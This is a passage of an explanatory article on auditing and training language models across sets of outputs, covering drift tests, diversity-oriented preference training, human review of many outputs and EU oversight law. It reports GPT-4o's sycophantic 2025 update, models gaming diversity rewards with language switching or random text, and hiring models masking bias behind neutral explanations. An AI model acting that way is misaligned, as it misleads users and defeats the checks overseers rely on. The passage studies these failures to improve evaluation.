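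The test works like a gambler who bets that the model has changed, starting with $1. For each prompt, the old and new models both reply, and a scorer rates the two replies. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each rating into a number between −½ and ½. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

[1 + φ(old rating) − φ(new rating)] / e^ε

where ε is the amount of change that the tester is willing to tolerate. If the true change is within this tolerance, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and raise the alarm at $20.

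Suppose φ is 0.2 for a clean reply and −0.2 for a toxic one, and ε is zero. A prompt multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when only the new reply is toxic and by 0.6 when only the old one is. If the first case happens on 10 percent of prompts and the second on 2 percent, the gambler will typically reach $20 after about 130 prompts.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models to different degrees. With up to 2,000 replies, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80 percent of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5 percent. But the test needs a reliable scorer for the behaviour, and it can miss a change that appears only on a few unusual prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger.

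### Describing a difference in words

A two-sample test can show that two sets of outputs differ without showing how. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues introduced a way to find out, in which a language model reads samples from two sets of text and proposes descriptions that fit one set better than the other. A second step checks how often each description is true in a larger sample. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* adapts this idea to replies for users with different names:

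1. A model reads pairs of replies and lists differences in plain language.
2. It merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
3. It labels a larger set of replies by whether each description applies.
4. The researchers keep the descriptions whose frequencies differ between groups by more than chance.

One resulting difference was that stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists. Some users might welcome that, so people still have to decide which differences are defects.

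The checking step matters because a model can always propose a plausible description. If it proposes 100 descriptions and none reflects a real difference, about five will pass a test at the 5 percent level, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are many candidates. If a description is true of 30 percent of the replies in one set and 35 percent in the other, the check needs about 1,400 replies from each set for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The proposing model reads far fewer, so it is likely to overlook small differences.

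Comparing sets of outputs can also help developers find the cause of a known habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins and other creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in a reply was harmless, but use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

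A later analysis found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as common per reply with that personality as without it. Researchers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality, because training can carry a rewarded style beyond the prompts on which the model learned it.

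### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Goblins were mostly a nuisance, but a shift in tone can do more damage. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's evaluations before release generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

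The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs up for a warm reply may be fair, but rewarding thousands of such replies can make the model agree with people when it shouldn't.

A general two-sample test wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI intended the new version to behave differently. An audit like Richter and colleagues' could have measured the shift, but only if someone had thought to build a scorer for sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look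 good.

### Whether a rule for each reply would be enough

A developer can catch some of these defects without these comparisons by writing a clear rule and applying it to every reply. If a user describes a reckless plan and the model calls it brilliant, that reply alone is enough to show the flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so in that case the company lacked a check that applied the rule. A milder shift is harder to catch with a rule. If a model used to encourage 60 percent of users with reasonable plans and now encourages 90 percent, each encouraging reply may still be fine.

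Rules for single replies can also fix a pattern, but only after someone has noticed it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the goblins to their source, so the company added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). A near-total ban like this works only when the right frequency is close to zero, which is true of irrelevant goblins but not of female protagonists.

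Checking each output against a rule will catch a gap between groups only if the rule determines the answer. If an employer tells a model to invite everyone with two years of experience, any wrongly rejected applicant is a visible error. But most employers use a model to weigh things that such a rule leaves out. If the rule allows either answer for borderline applicants, a model could invite all of them from one group and reject all of them from another without breaking the rule.

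A rule against considering race or sex doesn't solve this, because a judge can't tell from one decision whether the model followed it. Karvonen and Marks put four anti-bias instructions in their prompts, and the gaps still appeared in realistic settings. The models explained their decisions with neutral-sounding reasons, so reading the explanations didn't expose the bias either. Altering the models' internal activity to neutralise signals of race and gender worked better, reducing the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points. The researchers measured this reduction by comparing decisions across groups again.

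## Training models on judgements of sets

When a defect lies in a set of outputs as a whole, a developer can train the model on judgements of sets. A judge compares two groups of outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce groups like it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed this method for language and image models in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. Their examples include requests for a random digit and for a picture of a software engineer. In these cases people have no reason to prefer one output to another, but they can still prefer one group.

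### From two outputs to two groups

The method extends direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from choices between two replies without a separate reward model. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives each reply's probability in terms of its score, so a developer can also work backwards from the probabilities to the score:

s(y) = β · log [p(y)/p₀(y)] + a constant

This is the model's implicit reward for y. DPO minimises −log σ(d), where d is the implicit reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, and this raises the preferred reply's reward relative to the other's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference in rewards into the probability that a judge chooses the preferred reply. The constant is the same for both replies, so it cancels in d.

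Multi-sample DPO, or mDPO, uses the average implicit reward of each group instead. With ℓ(y) for log [p(y)/p₀(y)], the loss is

−log σ(β · average ℓ in the preferred group − β · average ℓ in the rejected group)

Suppose the preferred group is 1, 3, 7, 9 and the rejected group is 7, 7, 7, 7. The difference between the averages is [ℓ(1) + ℓ(3) + ℓ(9) − 3ℓ(7)]/4, so training makes 1, 3 and 9 more likely and 7 less likely, although nobody said 7 was a bad answer.

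If the rejected groups always have too many 7s, lowering the probability of 7 always reduces this loss, even once it is below one in ten. Wang and colleagues also reward the model for giving high probability to the outputs in the preferred groups, which pulls it back towards an even spread. They added this term to stabilise training, and found that without it the model tended to produce numbers outside the requested range.

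A second version, mIPO, replaces −log σ with a squared distance from a fixed margin c, so the push ends once the preferred group is ahead by c:

(average ℓ in the preferred group − average ℓ in the rejected group − c)²

Both losses are defined by averages over all the outputs each group represents, but training can use only k outputs from each. The sample averages fluctuate, and squaring turns the fluctuations into a bias. If ℓ has variances σ_w² and σ_l² in the preferred and rejected groups, the computed squared loss is too high by (σ_w² + σ_l²)/k on average. For example, if the true loss is 1 and both variances are 4, the computed loss averages 9 with one output per group and 2.6 with five. With at least two outputs per group, the developer can estimate the variances from the same samples and subtract the bias, which makes the estimate correct on average. This correction works because the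 loss is a square. The logarithm in mDPO has no such simple correction, so its estimate stays biased, though less so as k grows.

### What the experiments found

No person compared two groups in any of the four experiments. The researchers built the groups so that they knew, or assumed, which was better:

| Task | Preferred group | Rejected group |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | evenly spread numbers | unevenly spread numbers |
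| Pictures of workers | two genders and three races, one picture of each combination | the original model's pictures |
| Stories | Llama 3 8B, told to use five genres | Llama 2 7B, given no genres |
| General instructions | replies by Llama 3 70B | replies by Llama 3 8B |

For random numbers, they trained Llama 3 8B, which strongly favoured 7, on about 3,000 pairs of groups, then tested how evenly the trained models spread their answers to 100 new prompts. The group version spread its answers more evenly than the single-output version 95 percent of the time with the squared loss and 80 percent with the DPO loss. The single-output versions also beat ordinary fine-tuning on at least 98 percent of prompts. They use the same methods with groups of one, but their training labels still come from judgements of whole groups. Because 7 appears more often on the rejected side, a model can learn to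 favour it less from many pairs of single numbers. These experiments therefore test whether averaging over a group helps. They don't test whether group labels work better than ordinary verdicts on single replies.

For pictures, the researchers trained the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. They measured the chance that two pictures of the same occupation differ in gender or race:

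| | Original | Fine-tuning on preferred pictures | DPO | mDPO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.667 |

A gender score of 0.110 corresponds to a 94–6 split, and 0.353 to a 77–23 split. Imitating the balanced pictures gave about 85 percent of the total improvement, and comparing groups added the rest.

The story experiment also brought the mix of genres closer to even. The KL divergence from an even mix was 0.170 with DPO and 0.142 with mDPO on groups of five, and with the squared loss it fell from 0.125 to 0.050. The quality scores GPT-4o gave the stories rose from 10.57 to 11.48 out of 14 with mDPO. The preferred stories came from a newer model and also covered more genres, so the experiment can't separate learning to write better from learning to vary. mDPO's genre mix was more even with groups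 of three than with groups of five, so larger groups didn't always help.

The last experiment assumed that the larger model's reply was always better, so some labels were wrong. Averaging over several replies reduces this error. If the larger model's replies are better by half a standard deviation on average, and quality is normally distributed, one of its replies beats one from the smaller model 64 percent of the time, but the average quality of five of its replies beats the smaller model's average for five 79 percent of the time. Training on groups gave better results than training on single pairs, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-4o labelled a fifth of the data. GPT-4o's labels also worked much better than the assumed ones. Better labels may therefore improve single replies more than larger groups do.

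### More variety without comparing groups

Developers can also train on ordinary pairs of replies but choose each pair by comparing many replies to the same prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, sample many replies to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They take the most unusual of the high-scoring replies as preferred and the most common of the low-scoring replies as rejected, then apply DPO as usual. They can measure how unusual a reply is by its probability, the frequency of its words or a judge model's assessment.

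They tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. The original model gave the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so the method favored rare answers over common ones. They report that the answers were 45.6 percent more diverse than with DPO, and of better quality.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, leave the labels alone and change the penalty. The KL divergence from the starting model is a cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model gives replies that the starting model found unlikely, minus the trained model's own entropy, which is high when its replies are varied. Normally β sets the weight of both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and the optimum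 becomes

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(s(y)/α)

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B and the two were equally likely before training. In the usual model of preferences, A's score is then log 4 above B's, so training multiplies the odds by 4^(1/α):

| α | Share of A after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

In ordinary training, α equals β, which is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the model almost never gives the minority's answer. At α = 1, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues found that a value in between worked best. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in their dataset, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which a model shouldn't reproduce.

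Another approach avoids judgements and keeps the variety a model had before it learned to follow instructions. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) adds short tags to the pretraining text, describing features such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to write tags before each passage. When it later learns from example replies, the examples include tags but the model isn't trained to predict them, so the way it chooses topics stays largely the same. When used, the model first writes tags and then a reply that fits them.

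Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an average entropy of 8.56 across attributes such as genre and main character. Standard fine-tuning cut this to 6.88, while the tagged version had an entropy of 8.30, avoiding about 85 percent of that loss. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were nearly unchanged. However, the tags have to be in the pretraining data. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared, so the method can't easily fix a model that has already been trained. They also tested only fine-tuning on examples, not the preference training that often follows.

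### Which output earned the verdict

Reinforcement learning can use a score for a whole set of outputs, but the score doesn't show how much each output contributed to it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rewards outputs only for differences from their group's average score, so if every output in the group gets the set's score, the model learns nothing from it.

*Sample What You Say* solves this for cases where the prompt states a distribution. Each output's credit depends on how often the other outputs in the group gave the same answer:

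credit = 2 · (target share of this answer − its share among the other outputs)

If the count included the output itself, an answer that appears once would look more common than it is, and training would push the model towards fewer answers.

Take four coin flips: heads, heads, heads and tails. For each heads, two of the other three flips are heads. If the coin should be fair, the credit is 2 · (0.5 − 0.67) = −0.33. For the tails, none of the others match, so the credit is 2 · (0.5 − 0) = 1. After GRPO subtracts the group's average, the credits for a fair coin and for one that should land heads 90 percent of the time are:

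| Output | Fair coin | 90 percent heads |
|---|---|---|
| each heads | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| tails | +1.00 | −0.20 |

The same four outputs push the model towards tails in one case and towards heads in the other.

For a coin meant to land heads 0.5 percent of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent before training with the credit method and 4.1 percent afterwards, still about eight times the target. Across five kinds of distribution not included in training, the method removed 36 percent of the excess error. Training directly on the stated probabilities did nearly as well on those distributions, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by ten points, while the credit method barely changed it. So far the credit method covers only tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

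Free text often has no target distribution, only a measure of variety. *SetPO* computes a group's diversity with and without each output, and adds the difference, which is that output's credit, to its ordinary reward. In the earlier example of four metaphors about time, three are about flowing water and one is about a thief. If the distance between two metaphors is 0 when they share an idea and 1 otherwise, the average distance over all pairs is 0.5. Removing the thief metaphor lowers the average to 0, so its credit is 0.5. Removing a water metaphor raises the average to 0.67, so each water metaphor's credit is −0.17. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that when diversity is measured by average pairwise distance, ranking outputs by credit is the same as ranking them by their average distance from the others.

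*SetPO* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with one attempt per question, from 47.2 percent with GRPO to 52.8 percent. In number puzzles, it raised the number of problems for which the model found at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415. Variety during training apparently helped the model find better methods, so it didn't have to reduce accuracy.

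Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, divide credit by forming many smaller sets from one group. A set's score is its average reward times its share of distinct strategies, and an output's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. Suppose three of four solutions use algebra and are right, and the fourth uses geometry and is wrong. There are four sets of three:

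| Set | Average reward | Distinct strategies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| three algebra | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| two algebra, one geometry (three such sets) | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 0.44 |

The average score is 0.417. The wrong solution appears only in the better sets and gets a credit of +0.028, while each correct solution gets −0.009. GRPO on correctness alone would give the wrong solution −0.75 and each correct one +0.25.

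Orney and colleagues want this result because a promising strategy may fail many times before it works. In their tests, a 4-billion-parameter model solved up to 20 percent more mathematics problems when it had many attempts. Models trained with GRPO, even with a bonus for unusual strategies, solved fewer problems than the untrained base model at about 32 attempts and above.

They argue that all the outputs in a set should share its score, and so reject leave-one-out credit. *SPIRAL* (2026), another method for training on sets, does so for the same reason. In the example, though, shared scores and leave-one-out credit agree. Each solution is missing from exactly one set, so it gets high credit when that set scores badly, as it would in a leave-one-out comparison.

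Dividing credit among outputs, however it is done, cannot reward an answer that none of them gave. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) trains a model to find all of a patient's diagnoses across a group of outputs, and adds a separate training signal for correct diagnoses missing from the group. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids dividing credit between outputs by having the model list several answers in one reply and scoring the list.

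### What a group label costs

Human verdicts on groups of outputs would be slow to collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took about seven minutes to choose between two long replies to a difficult question. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of text, choosing between two groups of five replies would take about 35 minutes and produce one verdict, while judging five separate pairs would produce five verdicts in the same time.

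One judgement of a group can be more informative than several judgements of pairs. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare the paths of a simulated robot looking for an object in a house, and used their choices to estimate how much each person cared about five goals, including speed, exploration and safety. Every path in a group came from the same priorities.

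| Paths per group | Verdicts | Paths watched | Similarity to experts' priorities | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

The win rate is how often people thought that the robot's resulting behaviour fitted the intended scenario better than behaviour meant for another scenario. Comparing groups of two paths gave a win rate 17.8 percent higher (about ten percentage points) than comparing single paths, with half as many verdicts. People watched the same number of paths in each case, so grouping reduced the number of decisions but not the viewing time. With single paths, even 500 verdicts gave a similarity of only 0.897.

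This is encouraging evidence for group labels, but not for judgements of diversity. The paths in each group were alike by design, so seeing several made their common tendency clearer. Grouping averaged out chance differences between paths, much as it did with the noisy labels in Wang and colleagues' last experiment. The test also used only five scenarios, and groups of five did less well than groups of two.

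### Someone has to choose the target

Training on sets requires someone to decide what a good set looks like. Wang and colleagues' preferred sets of pictures had equal numbers of men and women, and of three races, in every occupation. That balance doesn't match most real workforces, and the categories leave out many people. A developer could use the same method to favour a political view by preferring sets of replies that lean one way.

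But training on single replies also produces a distribution, even if nobody chose it. If the view of an 80 percent majority ends up in 99.9999 percent of the answers, that is no more neutral than an even split, and fewer people would defend it. Critics can at least examine an explicit target. Developers can also take the target from other people. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for covering a set of perspectives collected from people, though someone still has to decide whose perspectives to collect.

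### Faking variety

A model can also raise a diversity score without offering anything new. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that a model rewarded for unusual word sequences in mathematics often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. It was also less accurate than a model trained without a diversity reward. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. Giving credit for variety only to the extent that the reply resembled the question led the model to add random text that looked loosely related to the question.

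For the first problem, a classifier that compares meanings led to more real variety than counting word sequences did. Judging the whole reply solved the second, because a reward model penalised the added text. Orney and colleagues likewise tell their judge model to group solutions by strategy and ignore differences in tone and phrasing. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) measures each reply's distance from its nearest neighbour, so one very strange reply can't make a group of near-copies look diverse. These defences make the diversity score harder to inflate, but the model still learns to produce whatever the judge counts as different, so developers need to check the results with a measure they didn't use in training.

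### A harmful output in a good set

The most serious safety objection is that a set can score well while containing a harmful output. In the geometry example, the only wrong solution received the only positive credit. If that solution had been instructions for a weapon, the same calculation would have made the model more likely to produce them.

Several methods therefore check each output before giving it credit for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives this credit only to replies above a quality threshold. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives it only to correct solutions and caps the amount. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) also excludes failed outputs from the diversity calculation, so they can't affect the credit other outputs receive.

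Requiring correct answers gives up the benefit Orney and colleagues want, encouraging new strategies before they succeed. Developers can treat wrong answers and harmful ones differently, since a wrong proof in training does no harm and can lead to a right one later. They could allow credit for wrong answers but give a large penalty for harmful ones, whatever the rest of the set looks like. Harm would then be judged response by response again, and the set-level score would be used only to choose among acceptable outputs.

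Such a check has to be very reliable, because a diversity reward favours rare outputs. If a judge misses an unusual kind of harmful reply, a diversity reward gives that reply extra credit for being unlike the rest, whereas ordinary training gives it no more credit than any other reply that passes. Lanchantin and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it picks the most unusual of the replies that the reward model rates highly, and that could well be a harmful reply that the reward model has overrated.

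## How well people can judge many outputs at once

Training on sets of outputs requires someone who can tell a good set from a bad one. Wang and colleagues didn't test this ability in their experiments. Few studies have examined people reading sets of outputs, and most of those used twenty short texts or fewer.

### One reply and ten replies

People who revise prompts often rely on a single result. In a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, cited in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), participants stopped when a prompt had worked once or gave up on a promising one after a single failure. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out that neither a single success nor a single failure is strong evidence of what a model can do. If one prompt works 70 percent of the time and another 50 percent, someone who tries each once will see no difference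 half the time, and 15 percent of the time only the worse prompt will work.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether seeing more replies changes what people think of a model. They recruited 19 people at their university and assigned each person one of four questions, such as who invented the lightbulb. Every participant read one GPT-4 reply to their question, a set of ten, and another set of ten in which similar sentences had the same colour. After each, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

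The questionnaires showed no statistically significant differences between the three conditions. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reif and colleagues cite it as showing that single replies foster undue trust, but the only support for that claim comes from the interviews, which were mixed. One participant said that different answers showed the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the differing replies very lifelike, and a third thought they showed how knowledgeable the model was.

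Several participants took agreement between replies as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check it on Google. But agreement can mislead, as it does in the study's logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, so a reader who went with the most common opening would get the puzzle wrong.

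### When the answers conflict

In a larger experiment on conflicting answers, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024, *One vs. Many*) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The participants then answered three comprehension questions, including the original question.

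People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. The effect on comprehension is less clear, since average scores were about the same whether or not the passages conflicted. Conflict raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the share of correct passages and whether a correct one came first. This gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for people who read three.

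Some participants said the conflict made them stop and reread. Readers with three passages, though, could resolve it more easily by siding with the majority. One was confident that the answer was Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

The researchers also counted how many people dropped their own first answer for the AI's, taking the majority answer when passages conflicted:

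| Passages | People who began with a different answer | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| one, or several that agreed | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| two against one | 54 | 38 (70%) |

Most worryingly, people who knew the right answer at the start usually gave it up when most or all of the passages they read were wrong. Of the 19 who read only wrong passages, 18 gave it up. When one of three passages supported the right answer, the share fell, but 11 of 16 still gave it up.

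These results come from one factual question, and the researchers chose the mix of right and wrong passages. They resampled their data to imitate models with accuracies from 50 to 98 percent. Throughout that range, comprehension scores rose when people read two passages instead of one, but fell when they read three.

### A graph or a list

Reif and colleagues began by interviewing 13 researchers, mostly PhD students, who use language models for open-ended tasks. The participants knew that a single output can mislead, and they often sampled five to ten to get a feel for a prompt. Before the model had an API, one participant enlisted her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Many started with automatic scores, but the usual final check was to read outputs in a notebook or text file and decide whether they seemed good enough.

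The interviewees cared about the typical output, the spread, the points where outputs diverge, and the outliers. They shared no definition of any of these for text. One had seen a model write stories with different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether these stories count as similar. Several found long lists of outputs overwhelming.

The researchers then built a tool called GROVE, which draws a set of outputs as one graph:

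1. It splits every output into words and links them in order, so that each output is a chain.
2. It merges words from different chains if they are identical or similar in meaning and occur in similar places.
3. It draws each output as a continuous line through the merged words, and makes a word larger the more outputs contain it.

If 18 of 20 biographies begin "Elara Voss was a pioneering", the graph shows 18 lines that run together through those words and then separate. The original texts are in a list beside the graph.

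In three experiments, crowdworkers acted as game designers choosing prompts for descriptions of monsters and places. Each participant used the graph for one batch of outputs and a plain scrolling list for another.

| Task | Took part | Analysed | Better display | Difference in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
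| answer questions about one set of 20 | 44 | 26 | list | 6 points (1.5 to 10) |
| answer questions about two sets of 20 | 40 | 40 | list | 10 points (4 to 16) |

The graph shows repetition as thick lines, whereas with a list, one participant said, you have to "remember what you read 20 lines ago". The list was better for details, such as which name came up most often or which prompt had produced a given sentence. Many of those questions were about frequencies, and a program that counts names would answer them better than a person using either display, although a person still has to think of counting names.

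The diversity result depends on a narrow definition, because the researchers counted whichever set was sampled at the higher temperature as more diverse. Both sets came from the same prompt at temperatures only 0.1 apart, so the lower-temperature set could by chance contain more distinct ideas, and a participant who noticed this would be marked wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people can recognise that a set of plots repeats one idea in different words.

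The exclusions also weaken the first two results. The researchers could analyse only people who completed the task with both displays, and some ran out of time with one of them. This excluded 11 people from the first experiment and 18 (41 percent) from the second. People who struggled most with one display may have been the most likely to be excluded, so the differences among those who remained could be too large or too small.

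In all three experiments, participants said the graph helped them better understand the range of outputs, even though they were less accurate with it in two of the three. An overseer's feeling that they understand a set of outputs is therefore poor evidence that they do. The researchers recommend combining the two displays, which most participants also liked, but didn't test the combination. They also found the graph unreadable for long outputs that differ from the first sentence onward, such as stories about Seattle.

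### Choosing which outputs to read

A released model produces far more outputs than anyone can read. A person or program has to choose which ones people see, and each way of choosing leaves out something different.

A random sample is the fairest choice, because every output has the same chance of selection and the sample's failure rate is right on average. But a small one misses nearly everything rare. The chance that it contains at least one output with a given defect is:

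| Defect occurs in | 20 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |

A person who reads 20 random outputs has a 98 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. By the rule of three, they would need to read about 3,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Even common features are hard to measure with 20 outputs. If 10 of 20 stories have a female main character, the true share could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent.

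In a stratified sample, the tester first sorts outputs into groups, for example by language or topic, and then draws from every group. This can provide more outputs from rare groups than a random sample would. Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are in Welsh. A random sample of 200 would include about two of them, while a stratified one could include 20. If two of those 20 are harmful and the other 180 outputs are fine, the overall failure rate is estimated by weighting each group by its share of all outputs, which gives 10 percent of 1 percent, or 0.1 percent. The unweighted rate, 2 in 200, would be ten times too high. Stratifying helps testers find a defect only if the defect is more common in some groups than in others. If one output in 1,000 is harmful in every language, a stratified sample is no more likely to contain a harmful output than a random sample of the same size.

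In clustering, a program groups similar outputs and a person reads one or two from each group. If 1,000 stories fall into ten clusters, reading one from each can give a good idea of the main plots, provided the display also shows the cluster sizes. Otherwise a plot that occurs 600 times looks as common as one that occurs five times. Clustering hides any difference that its similarity measure treats as small. If a cluster contains 300 nearly identical replies about a medicine and one of them gives ten times the right dose, a reader who opens one reply at random has a 1-in-300 chance of seeing the error. GROVE has a similar problem, because its users can merge more words to simplify the graph and can fade words that occur in few outputs, where a rare failure would appear.

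Colour highlighting leaves the whole text in place, so readers can see which sentences correspond but still have to read them. Swoopes and colleagues tested the highlighting from *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), which studied displays for sets of 10 and 50 outputs. They found no measurable reduction in workload, and suspected that participants may not have read all ten replies closely enough to feel the extra load.

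For rare failures, it makes more sense to show people the outliers, meaning the outputs least like the rest or those an automatic judge scores as most suspicious. If ten of 10,000 outputs are harmful and a judge ranks eight of those ten among its top 100, a person who reads the top 100 will see eight harmful outputs, compared with an average of 0.1 in a random 100. The reader can't work out the failure rate from these alone, though, because 8 percent of the selected outputs are harmful but only 0.1 percent of all outputs are. Mode collapse also produces no outliers, because if every story has the same plot, the least typical one has it too.

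A language model can also read the whole set and summarize it. This takes the least human time, but readers have to take the most on trust. "Most replies recommend seeing a doctor" could describe 55 percent of them or 95 percent, and the summary may omit a single reply that recommends something dangerous. As with machine descriptions of the differences between two sets, someone has to check each statement against a larger sample. This is practical when the summary gives a count for each claim and links to the outputs behind it.

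An overseer with time to review 100 outputs could look at perhaps 50 drawn at random, to see what is typical, and 50 chosen because they look suspicious. Rates have to be calculated separately for the two halves. No study in this area has tested which split works best, or whether people remember how a program selected the outputs they are reviewing.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

Laws that require human oversight mostly require people to judge individual outputs rather than many at once. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, as when a judge sees a risk score and decides whether to release a defendant before trial.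 The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that use facial recognition.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require, partly because they rely too much on the algorithm's advice. Second, having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes from vendors and agencies to the reviewer.

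Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

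Article 14 of the Act, the main European rule on human oversight, doesn't yet bind anyone. In July 2026 the EU passed an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that keeps the article's wording but changes when and where it applies. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. The EU can also limit Article 14 for some of those products if other safety laws protect people at least as well.

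Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers judging single outputs and judging many together, without separating the two. A person can reverse a particular output after reading only that one, but may need to see many to notice an anomaly. If a hiring model slightly favours one group, a trained reviewer with full authority could check every decision and never notice the bias. The article doesn't specify how many outputs an overseer should examine or whether anyone should count them. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which is closer to a duty to measure rates.

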